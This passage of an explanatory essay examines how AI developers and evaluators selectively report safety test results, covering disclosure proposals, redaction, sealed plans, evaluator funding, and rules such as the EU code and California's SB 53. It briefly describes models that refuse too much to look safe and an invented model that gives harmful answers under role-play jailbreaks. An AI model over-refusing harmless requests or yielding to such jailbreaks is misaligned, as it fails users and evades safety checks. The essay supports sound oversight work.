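- what they measured and how
- which model they tested, with its version and settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

In the post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, though a chart without intervals would show it ahead.

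ISED doesn't recommend preregistration or a list of every test, so an evaluator could meet all five minimums for each test it chose to publish and say nothing about the rest. The summary at the top of the post also has five points, but it replaces the body's point about conflicts of interest with advice to withhold sensitive details. An official who read only the summary would miss conflicts of interest, the disclosure that evaluators most often leave out.

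Anthropic published its own recommendations on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports three priorities for developers: defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting uncertainty.

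Defining the measure first is close to naming a primary outcome, but outsiders can't check a definition the company doesn't publish. Most of the advice Ryan describes is about building better tests, and little is about which results to publish.

Some of Anthropic's advice would still make a flattering summary harder to write. Anthropic points out that a model could score very well on a refusal test by refusing every question about suicide, while failing people who need help. It wants developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it agrees to harmful ones. Publishing the two figures together would expose a model that looks safe only because it refuses too much. Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may give in by the fifth. The invented company's model could have both problems despite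 its 97% refusal rate.

### When the full results are dangerous

The best argument against publishing everything is that some of it could help attackers or ruin the test. A set of questions about making a pathogen may contain the answers. A report that explains exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards gives others a method to copy. Even harmless questions stop being a good test of a later model if it was trained on them.

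These are mostly reasons to withhold the questions and methods. They seldom justify withholding a score, or the fact that a test took place. A score can occasionally be risky too, because attackers can learn from it which technique works best. In that case, the invented company could still have reported the most important fact, that 26% of harmful requests got through "with a known evasion technique", without naming role-play in the public version.

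The simplest remedy is to redact details and state the reason. STREAM includes an invented example in which a developer prints a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the genes and about 600 words of laboratory steps blacked out, and a note that the question's difficulty is close to the middle of the test. The visible text still shows how much detail the question demands. One such example reveals little. For the rest of a benchmark, ISED advises keeping a large share of the questions private, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training material.

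The developer decides what to redact, so a reader can't tell whether the hidden text is hazardous information or an embarrassing result. To address this, STREAM has the developer show the missing details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. That confirmation covers only what the developer chose to show, so the body would also need a list of all the tests to notice that one was missing.

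**A sealed filing** gives a regulator the plan or the results before publication. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer tells the British and American institutes in advance that its model will move into a higher risk category if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as scoring above the average human expert on two benchmarks or raising beginners' success by 30 percentage points. A list like that would have made Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 much easier to check.

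A developer can also seal a plan without a regulator by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the plan from the code, but anyone who later receives the plan can confirm that it hasn't changed. As with privately registered plans, a developer could seal ten plans and reveal only the most flattering one. Staff at a regulator that holds all ten could expose this if they read the plans and can speak publicly about what they find.

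An outside evaluator with access to all the tests and results could check whether the summary is fair. The evaluator would start with the list of tests, compare the results with the launch post and system card, and publish an opinion on whether those documents give an accurate impression. Readers would get a judgement about the unpublished material without seeing it.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaints about how one of Anthropic's risk reports presented the available evidence. But it thought Anthropic's argument from that evidence overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A review that checked only whether the figures were accurate would have missed this problem.

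METR wrote two versions of the review, one covering the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and the other accounting for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Letting a developer respond to criticism can improve its report, but it can also remove the evidence that the original was worse. METR preserved that evidence by explaining the main differences between its two reviews in an appendix. The review applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the newer Mythos Preview.

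### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A developer who dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model or choose another evaluator. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees also risks losing income. This does not mean that evaluators slant their findings, but readers need to know about these arrangements to judge how much weight to give an endorsement.

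Evaluation reports have rarely included information on how the evaluators were selected and paid. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports, seven of them from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute). All seven scored zero for this information, and the only three reports that scored anything were developers' own. The missing information about pay matters less for a government institute, because taxpayers fund it. But even a government institute may depend on a developer's cooperation for access, and only three of the seven reports included anything about the access or resources the evaluators had.

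METR was much more open in its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which described the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right to approve the text. Readers would have most of what they need if reports stated who picked the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see, and who could stop publication. The last of these matters most for selective reporting, because published reviews will look favourable if developers can block the bad ones.

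Some developers may also avoid the problem by making little use of outside evaluators. Business Standard reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it.

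Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time they release the model. They have to explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. They also include any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling prevents developers from picking the conversations that make their model look best.

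The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Under the code, developers publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but other readers have to trust it to do so.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their danger thresholds. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This creates a record much like the history of changes in a clinical trial register, although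 a framework is far less specific than a list of outcomes.

When these companies release a new frontier model, they also have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

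SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company can still choose which results to report on bias, invented sources or office tasks. It also decides how to summarise the results it must report, because the law has no equivalent of the equal-prominence rule for company accounts.

The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a launch post as well as a system card. In the invented company's logs, most of the harmful answers under role-play concerned weapons. If those answers were serious enough to pose a catastrophic risk, announcing only the 97% refusal rate might count as misleading. A court would have to decide whether leaving out a bad result is enough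 to make a statement misleading.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's final version closely follows California's law, so it is unlikely to make developers' public summaries much more complete.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could expose selective reporting, but only if the company hands over its full list of tests and lets the auditor publish an unfavourable opinion.

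Congress could also replace some of the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state AI law. He finds some good provisions in the draft but doubts that it is better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law. If a bill like this passed, what happened to California's public summaries would depend on what the federal text put in their place.
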